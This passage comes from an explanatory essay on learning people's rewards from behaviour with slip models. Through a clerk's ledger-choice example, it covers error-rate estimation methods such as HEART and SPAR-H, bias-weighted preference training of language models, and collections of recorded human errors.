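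The designer could avoid this by fixing β at zero during calls, regardless of what the clerk wants. This is equivalent to discarding the interrupted recordings, as Bernheim and Rangel would if they judged them suspect. It removes the false evidence but also the one correct choice, which is 10 to 1 evidence for the new ledger under the slip model.

A negative β would fit the clerk's recordings, because it makes worse options more likely. But with ten ledgers, it would predict that an interrupted clerk usually picks the ledger they value least. A clerk who makes a capture error picks the ledger they have practised most, which might well be the second best.

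Horter and colleagues found that judging only the situation can work much worse than judging the chosen answer. They trained a language model on simulated preferences that favoured the biased answer over the correct one three times out of four, so errors were in the majority, as in the clerk's calls. With β fixed at 1, the trained model answered 9.9 per cent of test questions correctly. Setting β according to how likely the question was to provoke a bias made no significant difference (9.4 per cent). Setting it according to whether the chosen answer looked biased raised the figure to 54.6 per cent. The test set had only 21 questions, but the gap is very large.

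The method depends on how well the judge recognises biased answers. In a larger experiment, performance improved by more than 80 percentage points on every type of bias that the judge identified at least 85 per cent of the time, and by no more than 1 point on types where the judge was close to guessing. The slip model also gives the clerk's two kinds of choice very different weights. It derives them from the slip rate and the habit policy, so no judge has to label each click, but the designer has to get both the rate and the policy right.

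### Explaining away a real preference

The main danger of a slip model is that it can dismiss what people really want as a slip. Suppose the other clerk, who opens the old ledger on purpose during calls, does so in all seven. With an assumed slip rate of 80 per cent, the recordings are only 4 times as likely under the correct explanation as under a slip. If the learner starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the correct explanation, it ends with odds of about 240 to 1 in favour of a slip. The machine will then use the wrong ledger whenever someone calls, although a random-noise model would have given the right answer at once.

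The learner could still recover. A clerk who slips in 80 per cent of calls should pick the new ledger in about one call in five, so after 35 calls in a row without a new-ledger choice, the evidence would outweigh the prior. But if the learner can raise the slip rate to fit the data, it will settle on 100 per cent, and no number of calls will correct the error.

In the extreme case, a designer could let the learner fit the habit policy too. The learner could then attribute everything the person does to habit, which would be compatible with any reward function. This is the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that ignores what the person wants. Reddy and colleagues faced a similar problem with beliefs. If they had watched people pursue only one goal, they could have explained every action by supposing that the person believed each button led straight to that goal.

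So a slip model is useful only if something other than the choice in question limits what it can explain.

One limit is to use the same slip rates across tasks. If the learner explains the clerk's use of the old ledger by an 80 per cent capture rate during calls, it must apply that rate to every other step where an equally strong habit conflicts with the goal. If the clerk makes almost no mistakes on those steps while the phone rings, the high rate becomes hard to defend, and it becomes more plausible that the clerk chose the old ledger deliberately.

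Beliaev and colleagues prove a related result about when a learner can identify the best policy in their mixture. A learner can mistake the best policy for a more decisive one and compensate by underestimating everyone's expertise. For example, if the best policy divides its choices 80 to 20 between two actions, the learner might conclude that the policy always takes the first action and that the demonstrators are unreliable. If expertise can vary separately in each state, the learner can't rule this out from the recordings. If the states draw on overlapping skills, lowering the estimated expertise in one state changes the predictions for others, and under certain conditions only the true policy fits. The proof assumes that the learner already knows which skills each state requires, and its conditions are easier to meet with more demonstrators.

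Sharing weights across tasks works poorly when the tasks are less alike than they seem. A phone call may disrupt the choice of a ledger but have no effect on typing a date. The designer can share the weights on practice and interruption but let each step adjust them, with a prior that keeps the adjustments small unless there is plenty of evidence for larger ones.

A designer can also fix the direction of each slip before looking at the recordings. The habit policy should come from what the clerk did before the firm changed ledgers, and the resemblance scores from the design of the menu. The model can then explain a return to the old ledger as a slip, but it can't explain every odd choice that way. Suppose the clerk keeps choosing, from a menu of ten ledgers, one that they have never used and that looks like none of the others. If the ordinary error rate is 2 per cent, spread evenly over the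 nine wrong ledgers, each such choice favours a preference over a slip by about 440 to 1. Similarly, the believed mode should be one that the device has.

Fixing directions does not separate the two original clerks, because the habit and the deliberate choice both lead to the old ledger. When the odds are near even after the learner accounts for the prior, the designer should ask the person. Suppose clerks correctly name the ledger they meant to open nine times in ten. Starting from 0.34 to 1 and even prior odds, an answer of "the new one" would bring the odds to about 27 to 1 in favour of a slip, while "the old one" would bring them to 3 to 1 in favour of a preference. If the odds already stood at 3,000 to 1, neither answer would change the conclusion, so the designer would not need to ask.

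Another approach is to request a new demonstration. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) directs a person's attention to aspects of the task that the original demonstrations left unclear, then records more demonstrations. Its learner assumes that the person's goal is the same in both sets but gives each set its own rationality parameters, because people attend to different things after a prompt. If a request to watch the ledger menu cut the clerk's slip rate during calls to 2 per cent, each new recording would shift the odds by a factor of 49. The request would need careful wording, because it could also hint at which ledger the designer expects.

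Testing people without telling them is more problematic. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026, *From Observation to Intervention*) study simulated users who repeatedly choose between options and learn which ones pay off, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose a user fails to notice half of all successes. An option that pays off 80 per cent of the time will seem to pay off 40 per cent of the time, and the user will behave exactly like one who notices every success of an option that really does pay off 40 per cent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that the observer cannot tell these two users apart, however many choices it sees.

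They then let the observer deliberately make an option fail. Users who discount bad news about an option they trust keep choosing it, while unbiased users soon give it up, and the difference was clear within 16 to 27 rounds. But this test can't identify users who miss half of all successes, because an option that always fails gives them no successes to miss. A test has to act on the suspected cause, as replacing the clerk's phone call with a noise would. Biechy and colleagues warn that this many forced failures would drive real users away, and they would prohibit fabricated outcomes altogether. They recommend testing people only with their consent and where little is at stake.

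## Where the slip rates can come from

The clerk's 80 per cent slip rate is invented. To use the slip model on a real person, a designer would need an estimate based on evidence. A rough estimate would do as long as it isn't too low, which for the clerk means below about 59 per cent. The designer also needs to know which wrong action the person tends to slip into, and most published error rates don't include that.

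### Multiplying a base rate

Engineers in the field of human reliability analysis have estimated error rates since the 1960s, largely to work out how likely accidents are at nuclear power stations. One of the field's first methods, THERP, divides an operator's work into steps that either succeed or fail. As *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) describes it, the analyst gives each step a standard error probability, then adjusts that probability for conditions such as workload or time pressure.

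HEART, a quicker method from the 1980s, does this with a single formula:

error probability = base rate × [(*E*₁ − 1)*w*₁ + 1] × [(*E*₂ − 1)*w*₂ + 1] × …

HEART's tables list each *E*, the largest factor by which a condition can multiply the base rate. The analyst judges each *w*, which is how fully the condition applies on a scale from 0 to 1. Analysts have also used versions of HEART outside nuclear power. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) cites work on railway dispatching and on fires aboard passenger ships.

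Suppose an analyst applies the formula to the clerk during a phone call. HEART's base rate for a quick, highly practised task that takes little skill is 0.02, the same as the clerk's error rate elsewhere. A shortage of time can multiply this by up to 11, and having to unlearn an old technique by up to 6. If the analyst sets the weights at 0.4 and 0.6, the slip rate is

0.02 × (10 × 0.4 + 1) × (5 × 0.6 + 1) = 0.02 × 5 × 4 = 0.40.

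With a slip rate of 40 per cent, the clerk's 20 recordings favour the false explanation by about 7 to 1, too little to overcome a sceptical prior of 1,000 to 1 against it. But another analyst might reasonably halve both weights, which would lower the rate to 15 per cent and raise the odds to about 1,800 to 1, enough to overcome that prior. The choice of task category matters even more. HEART has a separate category, with a base rate of 0.0004, for completely familiar tasks that a trained person does several times an hour. Posting invoices could fit this category too, and the first analyst's weights would then give a slip rate of 0.8 per cent.

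The formula can also give probabilities above 1. If both conditions apply fully, the result is 0.02 × 11 × 6, or 1.32, which the analyst has to cap at 1. SPAR-H, a method developed for the US nuclear regulator, avoids this when three or more conditions are unfavourable. Its correction in effect multiplies the odds of an error instead of the probability. Applied to the odds, the first analyst's factor of 20 gives an error probability of 29 per cent, and the full factor of 66 gives 57 per cent.

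The slip model sets slip rates with a logistic function, so multiplying the odds of a slip by a factor is the same as adding the factor's logarithm inside that function. A designer could therefore use each logarithm as a starting value for a weight. The clerk's phone multiplies the odds by about 196, three times as much as both HEART conditions at full strength, so nobody would predict such a high slip rate from those two conditions alone.

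According to *TEAM-SimHRA*, the standard methods treat these factors as fixed multipliers, although the factors interact and change as events unfold. Time pressure and habit, for example, interacted in Hardwick's experiment. Time pressure produced many more old-key errors after four days of practice than after minimal practice, so no single multiplier for time pressure could fit both cases. One remedy is to estimate rates for particular combinations of circumstances. According to *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023), a newer collection called IDHEAS-DATA covers 20 influences, including interruptions and familiarity, and gives error probabilities for 555 combinations of circumstances and actions.

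Researchers have tested methods of this kind by comparing analysts' predictions with what real crews did in simulators. Lois, Dang and colleagues (2009) report the pilot phase of one such international study, at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2011) published the second phase. In another study, in the United States, several teams applied each method so that researchers could separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The researchers identified parts of the methods that analysts might apply differently, with different results.

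Simulator tests can't check very low error rates, though, because they involve too few crews. Twenty crews would probably all succeed whether the true error rate was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

HEART is therefore more useful for comparing situations than for estimating the rate in any one of them. It also gives only the probability that a step goes wrong. The designer might learn from it that phone calls should get a large weight, but would still need the habit policy to predict that the clerk will pick the old ledger.

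### Watching people whose goal is known

A more direct method is to watch the person do tasks whose goal the designer already knows. The firm could give the clerk invoices that all belong in the new ledger, then count how often the clerk picks the old one during calls. The count gives both the rate and the direction of the slips.

The sample of calls used to estimate the slip rate has to be fairly large. If the clerk slips in 6 of 7 calls, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 42 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. With 40 slips in 50 calls, it narrows to between 66 and 90 per cent, so even the lower end is above the 59 per cent that the slip model requires.

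Counting works only for errors that the designer thought to look for. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn people's whole way of planning from tasks with known goals. They simulated 12 kinds of people, including short-sighted and overconfident ones, who moved around small grids with rewards on seven squares. A neural network learned to imitate their planning from 7,000 policies and the rewards that had produced them. The researchers then used the network to infer the rewards behind another 1,000 policies.

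A machine that acted on the inferred rewards earned 89.5 per cent of the maximum on average. The average was 79.7 per cent when the network had learned from Boltzmann-rational planners instead, and 67.0 per cent when it had learned from perfect planners.

Another version of the method used no known rewards. It started from a network trained on perfect planners, then adjusted the network and the rewards together, and earned 86.4 per cent. Without that starting point it earned less than 3 per cent. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof would lead one to expect this, since the training then included no assumption that people usually pursue what they want.

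Shah and colleagues were still rather pessimistic, because neural networks plan imprecisely. For people who planned perfectly, an exact planning program recovered 98.1 per cent of the maximum reward and the learned network only 86.9 per cent. They concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases. Their averages are more encouraging, since the exact program, which could not adapt to anyone's biases, earned only 71.9 per cent across all 12 kinds of people.

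The method assumes that people plan the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may use different shortcuts for different tasks. It is probably even stronger for capture errors, since the clerk's habit conflicts with the goal at the ledger menu but may agree with it at the next step.

### Learning the reward directly

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, use no model of planning. Their network takes recordings of someone's behaviour and a state, and predicts the reward in that state. It learns from many tasks, each with recordings and a set of states labelled with their true rewards. On Shah's grids, it did at least as well as Shah's method for every kind of simulated person.

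Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, as the training data grow, the network's estimate approaches the average of the reward functions that could have produced the recordings, weighted by their probability. A machine that follows this estimate does as well on average as the recordings allow. The proof assumes that the network can represent this weighted average, that training finds the best fit, and that new recordings come from the same distribution as the training recordings. Nobody has to describe how people err, but the last assumption requires that the pattern of their errors stay the same.

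Slips may well violate that condition. The clerk's slip rate will fall as the new routine replaces the old one, and Radović's participants coped better with interruptions once they expected them. A network trained on the clerk's first month, or on recordings from a quiet office, could misread later recordings with no sign of the error.

Even if behaviour stays the same, the method can't separate the slipping clerk from the deliberate one when their recordings are identical. It would weight each explanation by how common it was in the training data. If 1 in 100 clerks with such recordings had opened the old ledger on purpose, the network would in effect give that explanation a probability of 1 per cent. That is better than a designer's guess if the training data reflect what clerks want. But a designer who assigns the goals also decides how common each one is. If every training task called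 for the new ledger, the network would learn to treat every choice of the old one as a slip.

Schwarzer and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated robot arm. In one set of demonstrations, the arm always reached for a point displaced from the goal by a fixed rule. The network still inferred the goal almost perfectly, because each goal led to a different point. It did less well when the arm's errors were highly random. Capture errors would also be harder for the network than a fixed displacement, because a habit leads to the same action whatever the goal.

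The amount of data needed depends heavily on the task. In a harder set of demonstrations, the arm circled around a wrong position. With 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states for each, a machine trained on the inferred rewards got 93 per cent of the way to the goal in a reaching task. With 80 tasks, it got 50 per cent of the way using 100 labelled states each and 79 per cent using 1,000 each. When the arm had to pick up and place an object, the largest data set gave 78 per cent and the smallest 2 per cent. A firm might manage to record 80 tasks with known goals, but recording 1,280 would be a large undertaking.

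### Judging each choice

Horter and colleagues avoid measuring error rates altogether. If their language model puts the probability that a bias affected a choice at *D*, they set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(θ − *D*))),

where θ is a threshold and *k* controls how sharply β falls as *D* passes it. A choice that looks sound gets a β close to 1, and one that looks biased gets a β close to 0.

Their larger experiment used about 29,000 questions designed to provoke 29 different biases. They turned each question into a choice between the right answer and the answer the bias favours, then generated labels marking one or the other as preferred. They trained a language model on these labels and tested it on new questions. Before this training, it got 42.4 per cent right.

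| Biased labels for each sound label | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with β set for each choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With fixed β, accuracy collapses once most labels are biased, and adding more biased labels makes no further difference. This fits Skalse and Abate's theorem, under which the result depends on whether the best action is the most common one. Horter and colleagues also tried other fixed values of β with three biased labels to one sound label, and these did no better.

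The judge in this experiment was a fairly small language model. Shown two answers, it picked the more biased one 82 per cent of the time, after Horter and colleagues had checked it on 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversed its scores for biases where it tended to be wrong. When they added noise to its judgements until its accuracy fell to 57 per cent, the weights still did more good than harm by their measure, although they did not retrain the language model to confirm this.

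This experiment differs from the clerk's problem in two ways. A program generated the labels, so the experiment can't show how often real people choose the biased answer. The data were also comparisons between two finished answers, whereas in a demonstration one slip can change the situation for every later action.

More importantly, the judge has to know which answer is wrong. In one well-known question, people judge whether a politically active woman called Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The second can't be more likely than the first, so the judge can mark it wrong without knowing what anyone wants. But to call the clerk's choice a slip, the judge would have to assume what the firm wants.

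A language model could still contribute a common-sense prior, such as that firms rarely want a different ledger because a phone has rung, but the learner should count that prior only once. If the judge lowered β for every choice of the old ledger, the learner would in effect count the prior again with each new recording. The deliberate clerk could then open the old ledger during a hundred calls without changing the learner's conclusion.

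### Chess players and mice

Large records of decisions with known right answers can show which features a slip model should include. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied chess positions with so few pieces left that computers had worked out the result of every possible move. They counted a move as a blunder if it threw away a win or a draw, and tested how well the player's skill, the time available and the difficulty of the position predicted blunders. Difficulty was by far the best predictor. In some positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

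This supports a model in which error rates depend heavily on the situation, but it provides little evidence about slips. A player who overlooks a reply has usually made a mistake rather than a slip, because they moved the piece they meant to move. One of the main measures of difficulty was the share of available moves that were blunders, and calculating that share requires knowing the goal. A reward learner would have to recalculate it for each reward function it considered.

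Error rates can also change while the situation stays the same. In *Mice Alternate Between Discrete Strategies During Perceptual Decision-Making*, Ashwood and colleagues (2022) studied mice doing much the same task as Mohammadi's. They modelled each mouse as switching between an engaged state and states biased towards one side. A state could last for tens or hundreds of trials. This model predicted the choices better than psychologists' usual account, in which errors on easy trials are lapses that occur with a constant probability, much as in the epsilon-noise model. Mohammadi's later model builds on this work.

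An average slip rate could therefore be wrong nearly all the time. Suppose a clerk slips 2 per cent of the time when attentive and 60 per cent when distracted, and is distracted for a tenth of the day. The average is about 8 per cent, which is four times the clerk's actual rate for most of the day and far too low for the rest. If the distraction lasts for several invoices, two slips in a row are about six times as likely as they would be at a constant 8 per cent. To estimate both rates, the designer would need many choices from the same person, in their original order. Most demonstrators would provide far fewer of these than the mice did.

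### Recordings of human errors

Several groups have recently built collections of recorded errors, mostly to train programs to detect people's mistakes. Loginova and Keller (2026), in *How to Correctly Make Mistakes*, describe PIE-V, which inserts errors into videos of people doing a task correctly. It can remove, add, swap or replace steps, or have the person carry out a step wrongly. A language model then rewrites the rest of the procedure to fit, and a video generator produces the new clips. They used PIE-V to insert 102 errors and 27 corrections into 50 recordings of tasks such as making coffee and fitting a bicycle wheel.

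PIE-V uses relative error rates of 0.10 for the beginning of a task, 0.19 for the middle and 0.14 for the end. Loginova and Keller set these rates by hand, guided by psychological theory, so a learner trained on the videos would only recover their assumptions. Five human raters gave the inserted errors an average of 3.41 out of 5 for plausibility, compared with about 3.7 for three of the four existing collections. Even a perfect score would not show that people make these errors as often as PIE-V inserts them.

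PIE-V has no separate category for capture errors. Loginova and Keller mention them under "wrong execution", but list competition between schemas, which is how Norman explains capture, under "substitution". Norman's example of driving home without the fish could belong to either category.

The existing collections have a different problem. Loginova and Keller describe the errors in EgoOops, one of these collections, as mostly staged. A staged error is deliberate, so it isn't a slip, and its frequency depends on the script. In another collection, EgoPER, the raters judged only 51 per cent of the labelled errors to be real errors and the rest to be harmless variations.

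Robot demonstrations provide some unstaged errors. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReSTEP, a collection of 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles. When operators controlled the robot remotely, errors occurred in 18 of 1,953 parcel recordings (0.9 per cent) and 66 of 959 bottle recordings (6.9 per cent). In another 244 bottle recordings, the robot acted by itself and an operator stepped in when necessary. Errors occurred in 179 of these, but many were presumably the robot's.

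Every ReSTEP recording ends in success, including those with errors. The labels mark the frames where something went wrong, such as a dropped object or an empty grasp. They don't show whether the operator pressed the wrong button, misjudged a distance or did everything right while the gripper failed.

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier et al., 2026) comes closer to recording slips themselves. The researchers asked 64 people to think aloud while playing video games whose rules they had to discover. This let them separate false beliefs about the rules and failed plans from "execution deviations", in which the player's input differed from what they intended, as when one player clicked just outside the edge of a control. They confirmed 136 deviations in 136,876 actions, or about 1 in 1,000, and the players corrected all but two.

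The true rate may be higher, because players didn't say everything they were thinking, and Liu and colleagues kept only the games that players completed. Players also have little chance to fall into old routines in a new game, so new games are a poor place to look for capture errors.

| Collection | Activity | Error labels | Record of what the person intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-V | Everyday tasks, with inserted errors | Deletion, insertion, substitution, transposition, wrong execution | None |
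| EgoPER | Cooking | Omission, addition, modification, slip, correction | None |
| EgoOops | Experiments and assembly | Wrong object, wrong grasp, wrong method, unintended action, correction, other | None |
| CaptainCook4D | Cooking | Measurement, timing, temperature, technique, missing step, wrong order | None |
| ReSTEP | Remote control of a robot | Frames containing an error | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Unfamiliar video games | False belief, failed plan, execution deviation | Spoken thoughts |

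None of these collections has separate labels for capture errors or mode errors, let alone labels paired with records of the practice, interruptions and device modes that would explain them. EgoPER has a label for slips but doesn't divide them by cause. The wrong-object label in EgoOops is the closest to description errors, but someone who picks up the wrong object may instead have misunderstood the instructions.

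A designer could consult research on everyday habits for the direction of capture errors. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, gathered 571 pairs of cues and habitual actions from such research to make virtual characters behave more like people. Their characters rely more on habit when they are stressed, mentally exhausted or have a lot to think about, by amounts based on published studies. These amounts are not slip rates, because a character does whatever scores highest after the program weighs habit against goals, and many of its habitual actions would serve its goals well.

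Researchers could collect better data with existing methods. In the pedal experiments, Sellen and colleagues knew what each participant was trying to type, recorded the editor's mode and controlled the interruptions, so they could count mode errors directly. To count capture errors the same way, researchers would also have to record how often each person had practised the competing routine, as Wagner and colleagues did with key presses.
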